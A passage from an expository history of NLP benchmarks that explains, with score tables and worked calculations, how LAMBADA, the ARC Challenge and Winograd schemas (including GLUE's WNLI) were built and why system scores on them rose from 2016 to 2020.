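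The Story Cloze results partly support the explanation based on missing knowledge. Readers need to know what a man on one knee is likely to do next, and early systems seldom did. But GPT-3 got such knowledge from raw text rather than a database. *Incorporating Structured Commonsense Knowledge in Story Completion* (2018) did use a database, ConceptNet, a large collection of everyday facts. It found that 65% of the words in the stories had entries there, but a word's entry may not contain the fact that a particular story requires.

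### Filtering the LAMBADA passages

LAMBADA uses passages from unpublished novels so that knowledge of famous books would not help. Each passage has at least 50 words of context, followed by a sentence with its last word missing. An initial filter removed any passage in which at least one of four language models gave the right word a probability of 0.00175 (about 1 in 570) or more. A model's first choice almost always has a higher probability than that, so these four models would get nearly every remaining passage wrong.

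People then tested the passages in three steps:

1. One person read the whole passage and guessed the last word.
2. If the guess was right, a second person did the same.
3. If that guess was right too, up to ten others saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each.

A passage entered the dataset only if the first two people both succeeded and the other ten all failed. About one in 25 passages qualified, leaving 10,022 at an average cost of $1.24 each.

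The human filter favoured passages in which the missing word had already appeared. These make up more than 80% of LAMBADA, compared with less than 15% of the passages before filtering. Nearly half of the answers are names, which readers can guess easily if they have just seen them but almost never otherwise.

The near-zero scores of 2016 were therefore no surprise, and *The LAMBADA dataset* notes that standard language models were bound to fail "by design".

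### Choosing a word from the passage

*Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension* (Chu et al., 2017) raised the best LAMBADA score to 49.0% by treating the last sentence as a question with a blank and requiring the answer to be a word from the earlier text. Its systems could not get the right answer on the 17% of passages where that word does not appear earlier.

In one LAMBADA passage, several people are discussing a craftsman. Gabriel speaks, then Heather, then Flannery. The last sentence is "And Polish, to boot," followed by "said" and a blank, and the missing word is "Gabriel". In a novel, almost any name could follow "said", and so could "he" or "she". Suppose a language model gives "he" a probability of 10%, "Gabriel" 0.1%, "Heather" 0.05% and "Flannery" 0.01%. Its top prediction, "he", is wrong. A filter that removes pronouns and every word not in the passage would make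 "Gabriel" the top prediction. The filter leaves three plausible candidates instead of thousands, but it doesn't improve the model's understanding of the conversation.

A system can do better than this by learning how conversations work. For example, Flannery has just spoken and so is unlikely to speak next. Chu and colleagues used neural readers, which use attention, as BiDAF does, to give each position *i* in the earlier text a weight αᵢ. In the most successful readers, the score of a candidate word *w* is the sum of the weights wherever it appears:

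P(*w*) = Σ αᵢ, over all positions *i* where *w* occurs

A name that appears twice with weights of 0.2 and 0.25 therefore beats one that appears once with a weight of 0.4.

Restricting answers to words from the passage accounts for only a small part of the 49% accuracy. An LSTM language model with this restriction scored 9.2%, and always choosing the most frequent content word scored 11.7%. The reader models gained the rest from attention and from training on 1.6 million passages in which the last word also appeared earlier.

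Chu and colleagues did not claim to have improved language modelling in general. Their best reader scored only 9.3% on ordinary passages from the same novels, where the answer had appeared earlier in the passage just 14% of the time. The unrestricted LSTM of 2016 had scored more than twice as high.

A human annotator tried to guess the answers to 100 LAMBADA passages, got 86 right, and labelled what each passage required. The best reader model got 84% right on the 19 passages that only required tracking who was speaking, but 21% on the 24 that required outside knowledge, such as the fact that explosions make noise. The annotator got 88% right on those 24.

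### Format and language modelling

By 2018, other systems that relied on words from the passage had raised the score further. Neural readers reached 55.6%. Nabizadeh, Singh and Klakow reached 58.9% with a mostly feature-based system, described in *Outperforming Neural Readers Using Broad-Context Discriminative Language Modeling*. The system ranked possible words, kept the top ten, and used a small network to choose among them. Its most useful features came from counting which words tend to appear in nearby sentences of novels, and without those counts it scored 28.2%.

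Before GPT-2, these systems had closed about two thirds of the gap to the human score of 86%. Plain language models were much further behind. *Universal Transformers* (2018) tested one model, a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, in both formats. The model scored about 19% when it had to predict the next word from its whole vocabulary. According to *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019), it scored 56.25% on the reading-comprehension version.

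OpenAI's reports on GPT-2 and GPT-3 allow a similar comparison. The table's second column shows progress in language modelling, and the third shows how much each model gained from a change in format.

| Model | Plain next-word prediction | With a changed format | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 2016–2017 | 0% | 9% | Choice limited to words in the passage |
| Universal Transformer, 2018 | 19% | 56% | Trained to choose from the passage |
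| GPT-2, 2019 | 53% | 63% | Common function words excluded |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 76% | 86% | Worked examples in the prompt |

GPT-2 often predicted a word that could continue the sentence but not end it. For instance, "the" can follow "I don't care about", but it can't be the last word. OpenAI removed many of these mistakes by excluding common function words. For GPT-3, examples in the prompt showed that the answer had to be a single final word. One example was not enough and lowered the score to about 73%.

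The comparison is not exact, because Chu and colleagues trained their LSTM on different passages from those used for the 2016 LSTM, and the Universal Transformer learned the two formats separately. But the changes in format gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 only about 10 points each, while scores on plain prediction rose by 57 points between 2018 and 2020. GPT-2 beat the feature-based system by just 4 points, but it improved much more on earlier models in the same format.

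Size explains part of this rise. With function words excluded, the smallest GPT-2 model scored 46% and the largest 63%, although both were trained on the same text. Google's PaLM, a still larger model, reached about 90% in 2022 with examples in the prompt. The human score of 86% comes from one person's answers on 100 passages, so its standard error is 3.5 points. GPT-3 did about as well as that person, but two other people had correctly guessed the final word of each passage before it was added to the dataset. Developers of current models seldom report LAMBADA scores because the test no longer distinguishes those models well.

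A shortage of labels fits LAMBADA worst of the four explanations, because any novel supplies training examples. Missing knowledge was an obstacle in roughly a quarter of the passages, too few to explain scores near zero. The language-model filter and a format that gave no credit for a plausible but incorrect word explain those scores better. But the filter cannot explain why the Universal Transformer still reached only 19% two years later.

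The results on LAMBADA show that unused text only partly explains the slow progress. The task was language modelling itself, so models did not have to transfer what they had learned to a new task. The models of 2016 still failed, because they had learned too little from raw text about how the earlier parts of a passage determine its last word.

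## Science exams from the Aristo project to the ARC Challenge

Researchers built all the tests above to measure programs, whereas New York's education department writes its Regents science exams for schoolchildren. The Allen Institute for AI worked on these exams for six years with a system called Aristo, so one team's scores on one exam cover the years before and after BERT. On a hidden set of eighth-grade questions, Aristo scored 36.4% in 2014, 73.1% in 2018 and 91.6% in 2019. Two thirds of the rise had come by 2018. But on the institute's own benchmark, the ARC Challenge, every system scored about 25% in 2018, no better than guessing.

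### Aristo's solvers in 2016

*From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) traces the Aristo project to Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder, who wanted a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions about all of science. In a 2003 pilot, people encoded 70 pages of a chemistry textbook and its end-of-chapter questions by hand. A larger programme gave experts tools for entering knowledge, but it could not acquire textbook knowledge reliably at scale or handle questions in ordinary English. In 2013 the Allen Institute for AI started again with elementary school science. Aristo had to take the questions exactly as printed and gather most of its knowledge automatically.

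By 2016 Aristo was an ensemble of solvers, each of which scored every answer option. The retrieval solver joined the question to an option, searched about 50 billion words of web text, and used the search engine's score for the best matching sentence. A second solver measured how strongly the words of the question and the option are associated in the same text. For two words or phrases *x* and *y*, it computed the pointwise mutual information:

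PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [ p(*x*, *y*) / (p(*x*) p(*y*)) ]

Here p(*x*, *y*) is the probability that *x* and *y* appear within ten words of each other. Suppose "barometer" appears in one stretch of text in 100,000 and "pressure" in one in 1,000. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in one stretch in 100 million. If they actually appear together in one stretch in a million, the ratio is 100. The solver averaged the PMI over all pairs of words and phrases and chose the option with the highest average.

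Other solvers applied rules or searched tables of facts. Together they scored 71.3% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams from six years of fourth-grade exams (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2016, *Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions*). That was 23.8 points above an earlier system based on Markov logic networks, which attach weights to logical rules. The earlier system had done no better than retrieval. The exams had only 129 such questions, so the 71.3% score has a standard error of 4 points.

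### A question about daylight

One fourth-grade question asks which month has the longest period of daylight in New York State, with June, March, December and September as the options. A web search would probably find a sentence saying that the longest day is in June, so the retrieval solver would get the question right. If the question were about New Zealand, the answer would be December, but retrieval would probably get it wrong because most sentences about the longest day would still mention June.

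Khashabi, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Question Answering via Integer Programming over Semi-Structured Knowledge*, used the New York question to illustrate their table-based solver, TableILP. It links phrases in the question to cells in its tables, and those cells to an option:

1. New York State is in the United States.
2. The United States is in the northern hemisphere.
3. The longest day comes at the summer solstice.
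4. In the northern hemisphere, the summer solstice is in June.

Each possible link between two phrases has a weight between 0 and 1 for how well they match. TableILP finds the set of links with the highest total weight, minus small penalties for each table and row it uses. Constraints require the links to form one connected chain and limit how many can involve the same phrase. Peng and colleagues had applied the same technique, integer linear programming, to pronouns. If New Zealand appeared in both the question and the tables, the chain would lead to the southern hemisphere and December.

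The solver cannot build a chain if its tables have no row for New Zealand, however many facts they contain about solstices. People had to choose the tables' columns, using the syllabus, study guides and practice questions, and specify which columns in different tables could be joined. *Answering Complex Questions Using Open Information Extraction* (2017) notes that TableILP depended on these hand-defined joins over a small set of tables. The paper's solver, TupleInference, instead used facts extracted automatically from text and scored 11.8 points higher on more than 1,300 questions.

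On the fourth-grade exams, however, the tables were useful. TableILP scored about 61%, 14 points more than the Markov logic system and 10 points more than a retrieval system that searched the same table rows written as sentences. When Khashabi and colleagues replaced the wrong options with others chosen to mislead, the score of word association fell by a third and that of retrieval by a fifth, but TableILP's fell by only 12%. Combining these three methods raised the score 10 points above retrieval alone.

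### The contest of 2016

To see how outsiders would do, the institute also ran a contest on eighth-grade science questions between October 2015 and February 2016 through Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Schoenick, Clark and colleagues (2016) report in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* that 780 teams took part and 170 submitted a final model. Teams had 2,500 training questions. The organisers hid the 2,583 real test questions among almost 19,000 fake ones so that nobody could answer them by hand.

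Searching Wikipedia for each answer option scored 40.7%. The winner, Chaim Linhart, scored 59.31%, and the next two teams came within 1.05 points of him, about one standard error. Linhart estimated that search results alone could reach 55%. The rest of his score came from features such as the length of an option or whether it was a number. The top three teams all relied mainly on retrieval and thought that reaching 80% would require deeper reasoning with scientific knowledge.

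All three failed on a question about what earthquakes tell scientists about the history of the planet. The correct option is that the continents are continually moving. Another option, that dinosaurs became extinct about 65 million years ago, is true but has nothing to do with earthquakes. A search engine can find both statements in print, but that doesn't show which one answers the question.

### How the institute filtered ARC

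Because simple methods could answer so many exam questions, the institute worried that researchers would keep making small improvements to search. For ARC, it collected 7,787 questions for grades 3 to 9 and ran the retrieval and word-association solvers on all of them. The Challenge Set contains the 2,590 questions that both solvers got wrong, and the Easy Set contains the other 5,197.

The question *Which property of air does a barometer measure?* went into the Easy Set because the web text has many sentences stating that barometers measure pressure. A question about which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it went into the Challenge Set. The answer is luster, but no sentence in the web text states that luster can be determined by looking at a mineral, and "mineral" is strongly associated with "hardness", one of the wrong options.

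The table gives test scores from *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*. The last column averages each system's scores on the two sets, weighted by their 2,376 and 1,172 test questions, to estimate its score without the filter.

| System | Easy | Challenge | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, used as a filter | 74.5% | 1.0% | 50% |
| Word association, used as a filter | 77.8% | 2.0% | 53% |
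| Retrieval from a new collection of text | 62.6% | 20.3% | 49% |
| TupleInference | 60.8% | 23.8% | 49% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25% |
| BiDAF | 50.1% | 26.5% | 42% |
| TableILP | 36.2% | 27.0% | 33% |
| DGEM, an entailment network | 59.0% | 27.1% | 48% |

(The filters score slightly above zero on the Challenge Set because they got partial credit for ties.)

Without the filter, initial scores on ARC would have been about 50%. The choice of questions therefore caused much of the initial lack of progress, but a filter lowers another system's score only if that system makes mistakes similar to those of the filtering systems. If DGEM's errors had been unrelated to theirs, it would have scored about 48% on the Challenge Set too. It scored 27% because, like most of the other systems, it began by retrieving sentences that resemble the question. TableILP did not retrieve sentences,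 but its tables covered so little of ARC's broader syllabus that it scored only 36% even on the Easy Set.

Some Challenge questions were also harder in a more general sense. The two filters missed 33% of the test questions in common, compared with the 24% or so (0.50 × 0.47) expected if their errors had been independent.

Along with the questions, the institute released 14 million science sentences from the web, which usually contained the necessary knowledge. Its researchers judged from a sample that the sentences mentioned something relevant to about 95% of Challenge questions. One question asks what happens to a rocket's mass and weight once it escapes Earth's gravity. No sentence describes that rocket, but one says that a person who went to the Moon would have the same mass but a different weight. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*,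 Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) also found that the collection often held enough to answer a question, even though simple searches returned irrelevant sentences.

### Above 90% in 2019

Aristo passed 90% on the eighth-grade exam after the institute added two solvers, one built on BERT and one on RoBERTa. Clark and colleagues give the score of each solver alone and of the whole ensemble:

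| Solver | 8th grade | 12th grade | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 66.6% | 41.2% | 74.5% | Used as a filter |
| Word association | 69.1% | 47.0% | 77.8% | Used as a filter |
| TupleInference | 61.4% | 35.4% | 57.7% | 23.7% |
| Multee (entailment) | 68.9% | 56.0% | 64.7% | 37.4% |
| AristoBERT | 86.6% | 75.5% | 81.8% | 57.6% |
| AristoRoBERTa | 88.2% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 64.6% |
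| Whole ensemble | 91.6% | 83.5% | 87.0% | 64.3% |

The eighth-grade test has only 119 questions, so the improvement from 73.1% to 91.6% since 2018 amounts to 22 more correct answers. Scores also rose on the larger question sets. On the ARC Challenge, AristoBERT beat the best older solver by 20 points, and replacing BERT with RoBERTa added another 7.

The older solvers contributed little to the final scores. On the eighth-grade exam, the ensemble got four more questions right than AristoRoBERTa alone, and on the ARC Challenge it got three fewer. Its largest gain, 4 points, came on ARC Easy. But the institute had put a question in the Easy Set only if retrieval or word association answered it correctly, so an ensemble containing both was bound to look useful there. By 2019 the institute had dropped the table-based solver and the Markov logic networks.

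However, the retrieval solver also supplied text to AristoBERT. The model received up to ten retrieved sentences, followed by the question and one option, and scored that option. The institute first fine-tuned it on 87,866 reading-comprehension questions from English exams in Chinese schools, then on about 9,000 science questions. The jump therefore reflects pretraining, retrieved text and the large set of labeled English-exam questions, and the scores above do not separate their effects.

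Cues in the answer options explain only a small part of Aristo's performance. When Clark and colleagues retrained a version of AristoRoBERTa on the options alone, it scored 37.8% on the eighth-grade exam and 35.9% on the ARC Challenge, above chance but far below the scores with the question included. Professional examiners wrote the wrong options, which may be why these options revealed less about the answer than the wrong endings in Story Cloze did. The Aristo ensemble scored 93.3% on the eighth-grade exams of 2017 to 2019, which were not part of the original dataset.

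All these scores exclude questions with diagrams, which are common in the exams, and questions that ask for a written answer. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the Winograd schemas, had raised a broader objection before the project had much success, in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014). He pointed out that examiners ask about things children find difficult. They have no reason to test knowledge that every child has, which may be what a program lacks. A score of 91.6% is therefore weak evidence of common sense, even though many questions appear to require it.

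### The ARC Challenge after Aristo

AristoRoBERTa's score of 64.6% on the ARC Challenge left a lot of room for improvement. GPT-3 scored only about 51% in 2020, without fine-tuning or retrieved sentences, but OpenAI reported 96% for GPT-4 in 2023. The benchmark can no longer separate the strongest models, but researchers still use it to test smaller ones. For example, *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) includes it in English and in an Italian machine translation, and tests models with and without written reasoning before the answer.

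Part of the rise after 2020 came from a change in task format. Language models had usually scored each option without the others in the prompt. This made some questions much harder, such as one about whether a sidewalk will feel hottest in direct sunlight, in shade, under a puddle or under a picnic table, because the answer depends on comparing the four places. In 2024 Łukasz Borchmann argued that scoring options separately was the main reason the Challenge Set still looked harder than the Easy Set for modern models. When all the options appeared in the prompt, the score of a large Llama model from Meta rose from under 70% to over 90%. AristoBERT had also processed one option at a time, but fine-tuning had trained it to produce scores that could be compared across options.

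Adding options can also lower scores. Clark and colleagues gave each question four more wrong options, chosen to fool AristoRoBERTa, and then trained the model further on such questions. A single version of the model fell from 55.5% to 47.7% on the ARC Challenge. Chance accuracy also fell, from 25% to 12.5%, so the loss is smaller than it seems. Some errors were still strange. The model correctly answered that the condition of the air outdoors at a certain time is called weather, but switched to "gradient" when that was added as an option. *Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?* (2021) removed the options, so systems had to produce their own answers.

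### Knowledge that was already in the text

TableILP did badly outside the fourth-grade syllabus because it lacked the knowledge, but systems that could search 14 million relevant sentences also scored low, mostly because they failed to find the right sentences or to combine them. Pretrained transformers were much better at this, which supports the view that earlier systems had failed to use the text available to them. It is unclear how much the transformers relied on the retrieved sentences and how much on what they had learned in pretraining.

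Even Aristo's best version had trouble retrieving the right sentences. The institute examined 30 of its errors and found that the retrieved text supported the correct answer in only four. A shortage of labeled questions may also have limited the Kaggle teams, who had 2,500, while AristoBERT trained on far more. But the filter explains much of why early systems made little progress on the ARC Challenge, because the same systems scored close to 50% on the full set of questions.

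## Winograd schemas and the year WNLI stayed at the majority-class baseline

BERT raised Aristo's science scores as soon as the Allen Institute added it, but it failed on WNLI, GLUE's version of the Winograd schemas. From GLUE's release in spring 2018 until May 2019, no system on the leaderboard beat the 65.1% that comes from always giving the most common answer on WNLI. Scores on the standard set of 273 schema questions rose during the same months, so the difficulty of the schemas cannot have been the only obstacle.

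### The 273 questions from 2018 to 2020

| Date | System | Fine-tuned on pronoun questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 14 LSTM language models | No | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | No | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT (larger version) | Yes | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | Yes, on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | No | 88.3% |

Trinh and Le (2018) reported the 63.7% accuracy in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*. Their system answered 30 more questions correctly than the method that won the 2016 contest. It used no transformer, labelled schemas or database of facts.

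The basic way to answer a schema with a language model, which Trinh and Le call full scoring, is to fill in each candidate and compare the probabilities of the whole sentences. If *a* is the text before the pronoun, *c* the candidate and *b* the text after it, a sentence's probability is

P(*a*, *c*, *b*) = P(*a*) × P(*c* | *a*) × P(*b* | *a*, *c*)

P(*a*) is the same for both candidates, so it does not affect the comparison. P(*c* | *a*) is the probability that the candidate comes next, whatever follows it, and is low for a rare word such as "trophy". Partial scoring compares only P(*b* | *a*, *c*), the probability of the rest of the sentence given the candidate.

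Suppose a model reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because" and gives "the trophy" a probability of 0.001 and "the suitcase" 0.01 as the next words. It then gives "is too large" a probability of 0.004 after "the trophy" and 0.001 after "the suitcase". Full scoring multiplies the two probabilities for each candidate and wrongly picks the suitcase, 0.00001 to 0.000004, while partial scoring uses only the probability of "is too large" and correctly picks the trophy, 0.004 to 0.001.

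If we change "large" to "small" and swap the last two probabilities, both methods correctly pick the suitcase. Full scoring therefore gives the same answer to both sentences and gets one right, as would any rule that ignores the changed word. Whenever the changed word comes after the pronoun, P(*c* | *a*) is the same for both sentences of a schema, so it cannot help tell them apart.

Partial scoring raised the accuracy of an LSTM trained on books from 53.8% to 56.4%. The choice of training text made a bigger difference. Trinh and Le ranked web documents by how many words and phrases they shared with the test questions, and kept the top 0.1%, nearly a million documents. One LSTM trained on these scored 62.6%, while an ensemble of ten models trained on other text scored 61.5%. Choosing the text this way fitted the system to the test, even though the questions did not include their answers.

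Trinh and Le cite the models' frequent reliance on the changed word as evidence that the models had learned common sense. For each word after the pronoun, they divided its probability given the right candidate by its probability given the wrong one. In 97 of 133 correctly answered questions, the changed word had one of the two highest ratios. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many schemas have few words after the pronoun. Two words picked at random from "is too large", for example, would include "large" two times out of three.

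Trichelair and colleagues later found that the LSTMs scored 83.8% on the 37 questions that simple word association can answer and 60.6% on the other 236. The second score is still more than three standard errors above chance. But 131 of the 273 questions still make sense when the two candidates are swapped, and on those the score fell from 63.4% to 53.4% after the swap.

### Transformers without an advantage

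The transformers of 2018 did no better than these LSTMs at first. A transformer that Trinh and Le trained on Wikipedia for comparison scored 54.1%. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues, 2019) tested the pretrained models without further training. GPT scored 55.3%, the smaller BERT 56.4% and the larger BERT 61.9%.

OpenAI's GPT-2 was the first transformer to do clearly better without fine-tuning, and it used the same method of substituting the candidates. In their history of the challenge, Kocijan and colleagues list a 2019 system that combined an LSTM language model with web searches and scored 70.2%, only half a point below GPT-2.

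### How WNLI recast the schemas

To make a WNLI question, Wang and colleagues replaced the pronoun in a schema with one of the candidates and used the result as a hypothesis. For example, take the schema "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", whose other version has "comforted" in place of "yelled at". It can produce four pairs:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Follows? |
|---|---|---|
| Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset. | Jim was so upset. | Yes |
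| Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset. | Kevin was so upset. | No |
| Jim comforted Kevin because he was so upset. | Jim was so upset. | No |
| Jim comforted Kevin because he was so upset. | Kevin was so upset. | Yes |

A system classifies each pair separately. The pair about yelling and Jim might be in its training data, labelled "yes", while the pair about comforting and Jim is in the development set. The two pairs have the same hypothesis and their premises differ by a word or two, but the answer to the second is "no".

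This happened often enough for Wang and colleagues to call the development set adversarial. Suppose that a share *s* of its pairs have a near-copy with the opposite answer in the training set. A system that memorises the training pairs and repeats the answer of the closest one gets all of these wrong. If it guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

0 × *s* + ½ × (1 − *s*) = (1 − *s*)/2

With *s* at one half, that is 25%, far below chance.

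Memorising was also the easiest thing for a network to do with 634 training pairs. If every schema had supplied all four of its pairs, the training set would cover only about 160 situations. The development set, which researchers use to choose training settings, was misleading too. A network that always gave the same answer would score around 50% on it, higher than one that had memorised its training data.

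The test set's 146 pairs come from new schemas, so a system that has only memorised the training pairs should have to guess, and score near 50%. But "no" is the right answer to 65.1% of the test pairs, while the training set has equal numbers of each answer. A system can therefore resolve pronouns better than chance and still score lower than one that always answers "no". The larger BERT, without fine-tuning, was right on 61.9% of the 273 questions, and the same accuracy on WNLI would have put it below the majority-class baseline.

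### Whether the task was broken

BERT's developers left WNLI out of their main comparison to be fair to GPT, whose average it had lowered. They cited a note on GLUE's website about problems with how the dataset was built, and added that every trained system so far had failed to reach the baseline.

Nangia and Bowman objected to papers that explained away their WNLI scores by suggesting that the task was broken. The crowdworkers Nangia and Bowman tested scored 95.9% on the test questions, one of the highest human scores in GLUE. Nangia and Bowman argued that neural networks had a serious and sometimes unacknowledged weakness in learning from small training sets without simple cues.

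WNLI's test questions were sound, since crowdworkers could answer them after practising on only 20 examples. But the crowdworkers already knew how to work out what a pronoun refers to, and needed the examples only to learn what the task was. BERT had to learn the task from the 634 training pairs, and the development set penalised it for memorising them. The complaint about WNLI's construction was therefore also fair for a network trained in the usual way.

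### Turning the questions back

Kocijan and colleagues got past the baseline in May 2019 by converting WNLI examples back into Winograd schemas. A WNLI hypothesis is part of the premise with the pronoun replaced, so a program can align the two to find the pronoun and the candidate that replaced it. The program then treats every other noun in the premise as an alternative candidate. It hides the pronoun, and BERT gives each candidate a probability of filling the gap, as it learned to do in pretraining. If the hypothesis contains the most probable candidate, the answer is "yes"; otherwise, it is "no".

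They did not use WNLI's training pairs at all. Instead, they fine-tuned BERT on the easier pronoun problems that Rahman and Ng had collected, after removing six that reappear among the 273 questions. This left about 1,300 examples. For a sentence *s* with right candidate *c*₁ and wrong candidate *c*₂, training minimises

L = −log P(*c*₁ | *s*) + α × max(0, log P(*c*₂ | *s*) − log P(*c*₁ | *s*) + β)

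The first term falls as the model gives the right candidate, *c*₁, a higher probability. The second adds a penalty unless *c*₁ is more probable than the wrong candidate, *c*₂, by a margin. They set the penalty's weight α to 20 and the margin β to 0.2, so the penalty disappears only when *c*₁ is at least e^0.2 = 1.22 times as probable as *c*₂. If the model gives *c*₁ a probability of 0.1 and *c*₂ 0.2, the first term is 2.3 and the second is 17.9, so training mostly raises the probability of *c*₁ relative to *c*₂.

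They also generated 2.4 million examples from Wikipedia. Their program looked for sentences that contain the same noun twice, hid its second occurrence, and used other nouns in the text as wrong answers. When they examined 200 of these examples, they judged 45% to be hard and 45.5% easy, such as one that asks whether a voice belongs to Gaga or to syncopation. Most of the others had no clear answer. The table shows how much each kind of training helped the larger BERT:

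| Further training | 273 questions | WNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 65.8% |
| Generated examples | 61.9% | 71.2% |
| Rahman and Ng's examples | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| Both | 72.5% | 74.7% |

Without training on pronouns, BERT in the new format got 96 of the 146 WNLI questions right, one more than the majority-class baseline. After training on both Rahman and Ng's examples and the generated ones, it got 109. On the 273 questions, nearly all of the gain came from Rahman and Ng's examples, and adding the generated ones gave only three more correct answers. The generated data's contribution could easily be luck, and Kocijan and colleagues left testing its statistical significance for later work.

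Rahman and Ng's examples come in pairs that differ by a word or so, and this pairing also mattered. When Kocijan and colleagues trained the model on half of the examples, it scored 70.3% with whole pairs and 66.3% with one sentence from each pair. The pairs may have helped because their opposite answers force a network to use the word that changes.

The fine-tuned BERT's improvement over the LSTMs came entirely from the 236 harder questions, which cannot be answered by word association. It scored 72.0% on these, against 60.6% for the LSTMs, but did slightly worse than them on the 37 easier ones. When the two candidates were swapped, BERT scored 71.0% and the LSTMs 53.4%.

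The conversion has a small built-in advantage on WNLI. A program that picks at random among *k* nouns says "yes" 1/*k* of the time, so its expected score is

0.349 × 1/*k* + 0.651 × (*k* − 1)/*k*

Picking a noun at random scores 50% on average with two nouns and 58% with four, because more alternatives mean more "no" answers, and "no" is usually right. Random guessing can never average more than 65.1%, so it cannot explain the 74.7%.

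Other systems soon scored higher. In their history, Kocijan and colleagues report 89.0% on WNLI for RoBERTa and about the same for a BERT-based system by He and colleagues, both in 2019. They date RoBERTa's result to June, but the RoBERTa paper came out in July. All the systems in the history that address WNLI convert its questions back into pronoun choices.

### Six formats for the same questions

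SuperGLUE reused the same questions, this time as pronoun problems from the start, and its scores jumped in the same way. Its official BERT baseline scored 64%, no better than the majority-class baseline, while RoBERTa scored 89%. But RoBERTa's developers had changed the task format as well as the model. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, measured the effect of the format by changing it step by step from the one used for the baseline to the one used for RoBERTa. They tried six formats in all and trained RoBERTa 60 times in each, with randomly chosen settings:

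| Format | Test score | Standard deviation of validation scores |
|---|---|---|
| Say yes or no, given the vectors for the pronoun and one noun (SuperGLUE baseline) | 80% | 4 points |
| Say yes or no to a sentence with one noun filled in | 67% | 5 points |
| Train as in the row above, then choose the best of all the nouns | 86% | 6 points |
| Also train on all the nouns in a sentence together | 77% | 8 points |
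| Also make the nouns' probabilities add up to 1 | 77% | 7 points |
| Hide the pronoun and use the pretrained output layer (RoBERTa) | 86% | 2 points |

Choosing among the nouns can raise a score without any change in the model. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 that "he" is Jim and 0.3 that "he" is Kevin, and the answer is Jim. If the model judges each name separately, it rejects both because neither reaches 0.5, and it gets one of the two questions wrong. If it compares them, it picks Jim and gets both right. Training on all the nouns together also makes the task easier to learn, because the sentences for Jim and Kevin differ only in the name and the effects of the other words largely cancel out.

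The last format keeps the layer that predicted hidden words in pretraining, whereas the other five add a new, randomly initialized layer. Keeping the pretrained layer made RoBERTa succeed much more reliably. In the other formats, its results depended heavily on the random seed and the training settings, ranging from chance to the best scores published at the time.

Validation accuracy rose by 21.1 points for RoBERTa and 10.5 points for BERT from the SuperGLUE baseline's format to the one with the pretrained output layer. With the same change, RoBERTa's test score rose by only 6 points, from 80% to 86%.

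The gap is smaller in the test scores because Liu and colleagues combined the answers of the five models in each format with the highest validation scores, rather than testing a typical run. If validation scores follow a bell curve, the best five of 60 runs average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. That adds 7 points to a format with a standard deviation of 4 and less than 4 points to one with a standard deviation of 2, so selection alone would narrow the gap by nearly 4 points. Combining five models probably also helped the less reliable format more.

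Chance may explain some of the rest. A six-point difference on a 146-question test is about nine answers, with a standard error of around 4 points. The other test scores in the table are also erratic. Comparing the nouns without changing the training appears to raise the score from 67% to 86%, although the paper puts the benefit of multiple choice at only 2 to 6 points. Liu and colleagues considered the validation results more informative for this reason.

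They also found that the effects depend on the dataset. Choosing among the nouns did not help by itself on WinoGrande. It did help on SuperGLUE, but they did not regard that gain as progress in reasoning. They recommended that benchmarks supply the candidate nouns so that every team works with the same ones.

### Ability that the format hid

Scores on SuperGLUE rose 25 points, from 64% to 89%. The change of format accounted for most of that gain by the validation scores, but only about a quarter by the test scores. Both estimates can be right, because the old format usually failed to bring out RoBERTa's ability in a single training run with ordinary settings, but mostly succeeded when the best five of 60 attempts were combined.

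There is strong evidence that BERT had a hidden ability to solve Winograd schemas. The network that Google released in October 2018 could not beat 65.1% on WNLI, but seven months later it reached 74.7% with a different format and about 1,300 labelled pronoun problems. Those problems could have taught it the task, but hardly the range of everyday knowledge that new schemas require. The labels were also not enough without pretraining. According to the history, a 2018 network trained on Rahman and Ng's examples without a pretrained language model scored 56% on the 273 questions, although the 2019 paper gives its score as 63%.

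It is harder to tell how much ability BERT had that its WNLI score didn't show. If the history is right that He and colleagues' BERT-based system scored 89% on WNLI, nearly all of the jump on that test was possible with a model from 2018. But the same system scored only 75.1% on the 273 questions, and no BERT-based system in the history did better than 75.5%. RoBERTa with WinoGrande, by contrast, did better on the 273 questions (90.1%) than on WNLI (85.6%). The 273 questions are probably the better guide because they are the larger test and their answers are balanced. They suggest that BERT's limit was about 75%.

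The last 15 points on the 273 questions therefore needed more than a new format. RoBERTa had both better pretraining than BERT and WinoGrande's 40,000 training questions, so we cannot tell from its score which mattered. GPT-3's result is more informative because OpenAI did not fine-tune the model and scored it by substituting the candidates, much as Trinh and Le had done. Under nearly the same procedure, the LSTMs scored 63.7%, GPT-2 70.7% and GPT-3 88.3%. Neither labelled examples nor a change of format can explain that 25-point rise, although GPT-3's training text may have included some of the questions.

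## Why pretraining for understanding tasks arrived in 2018

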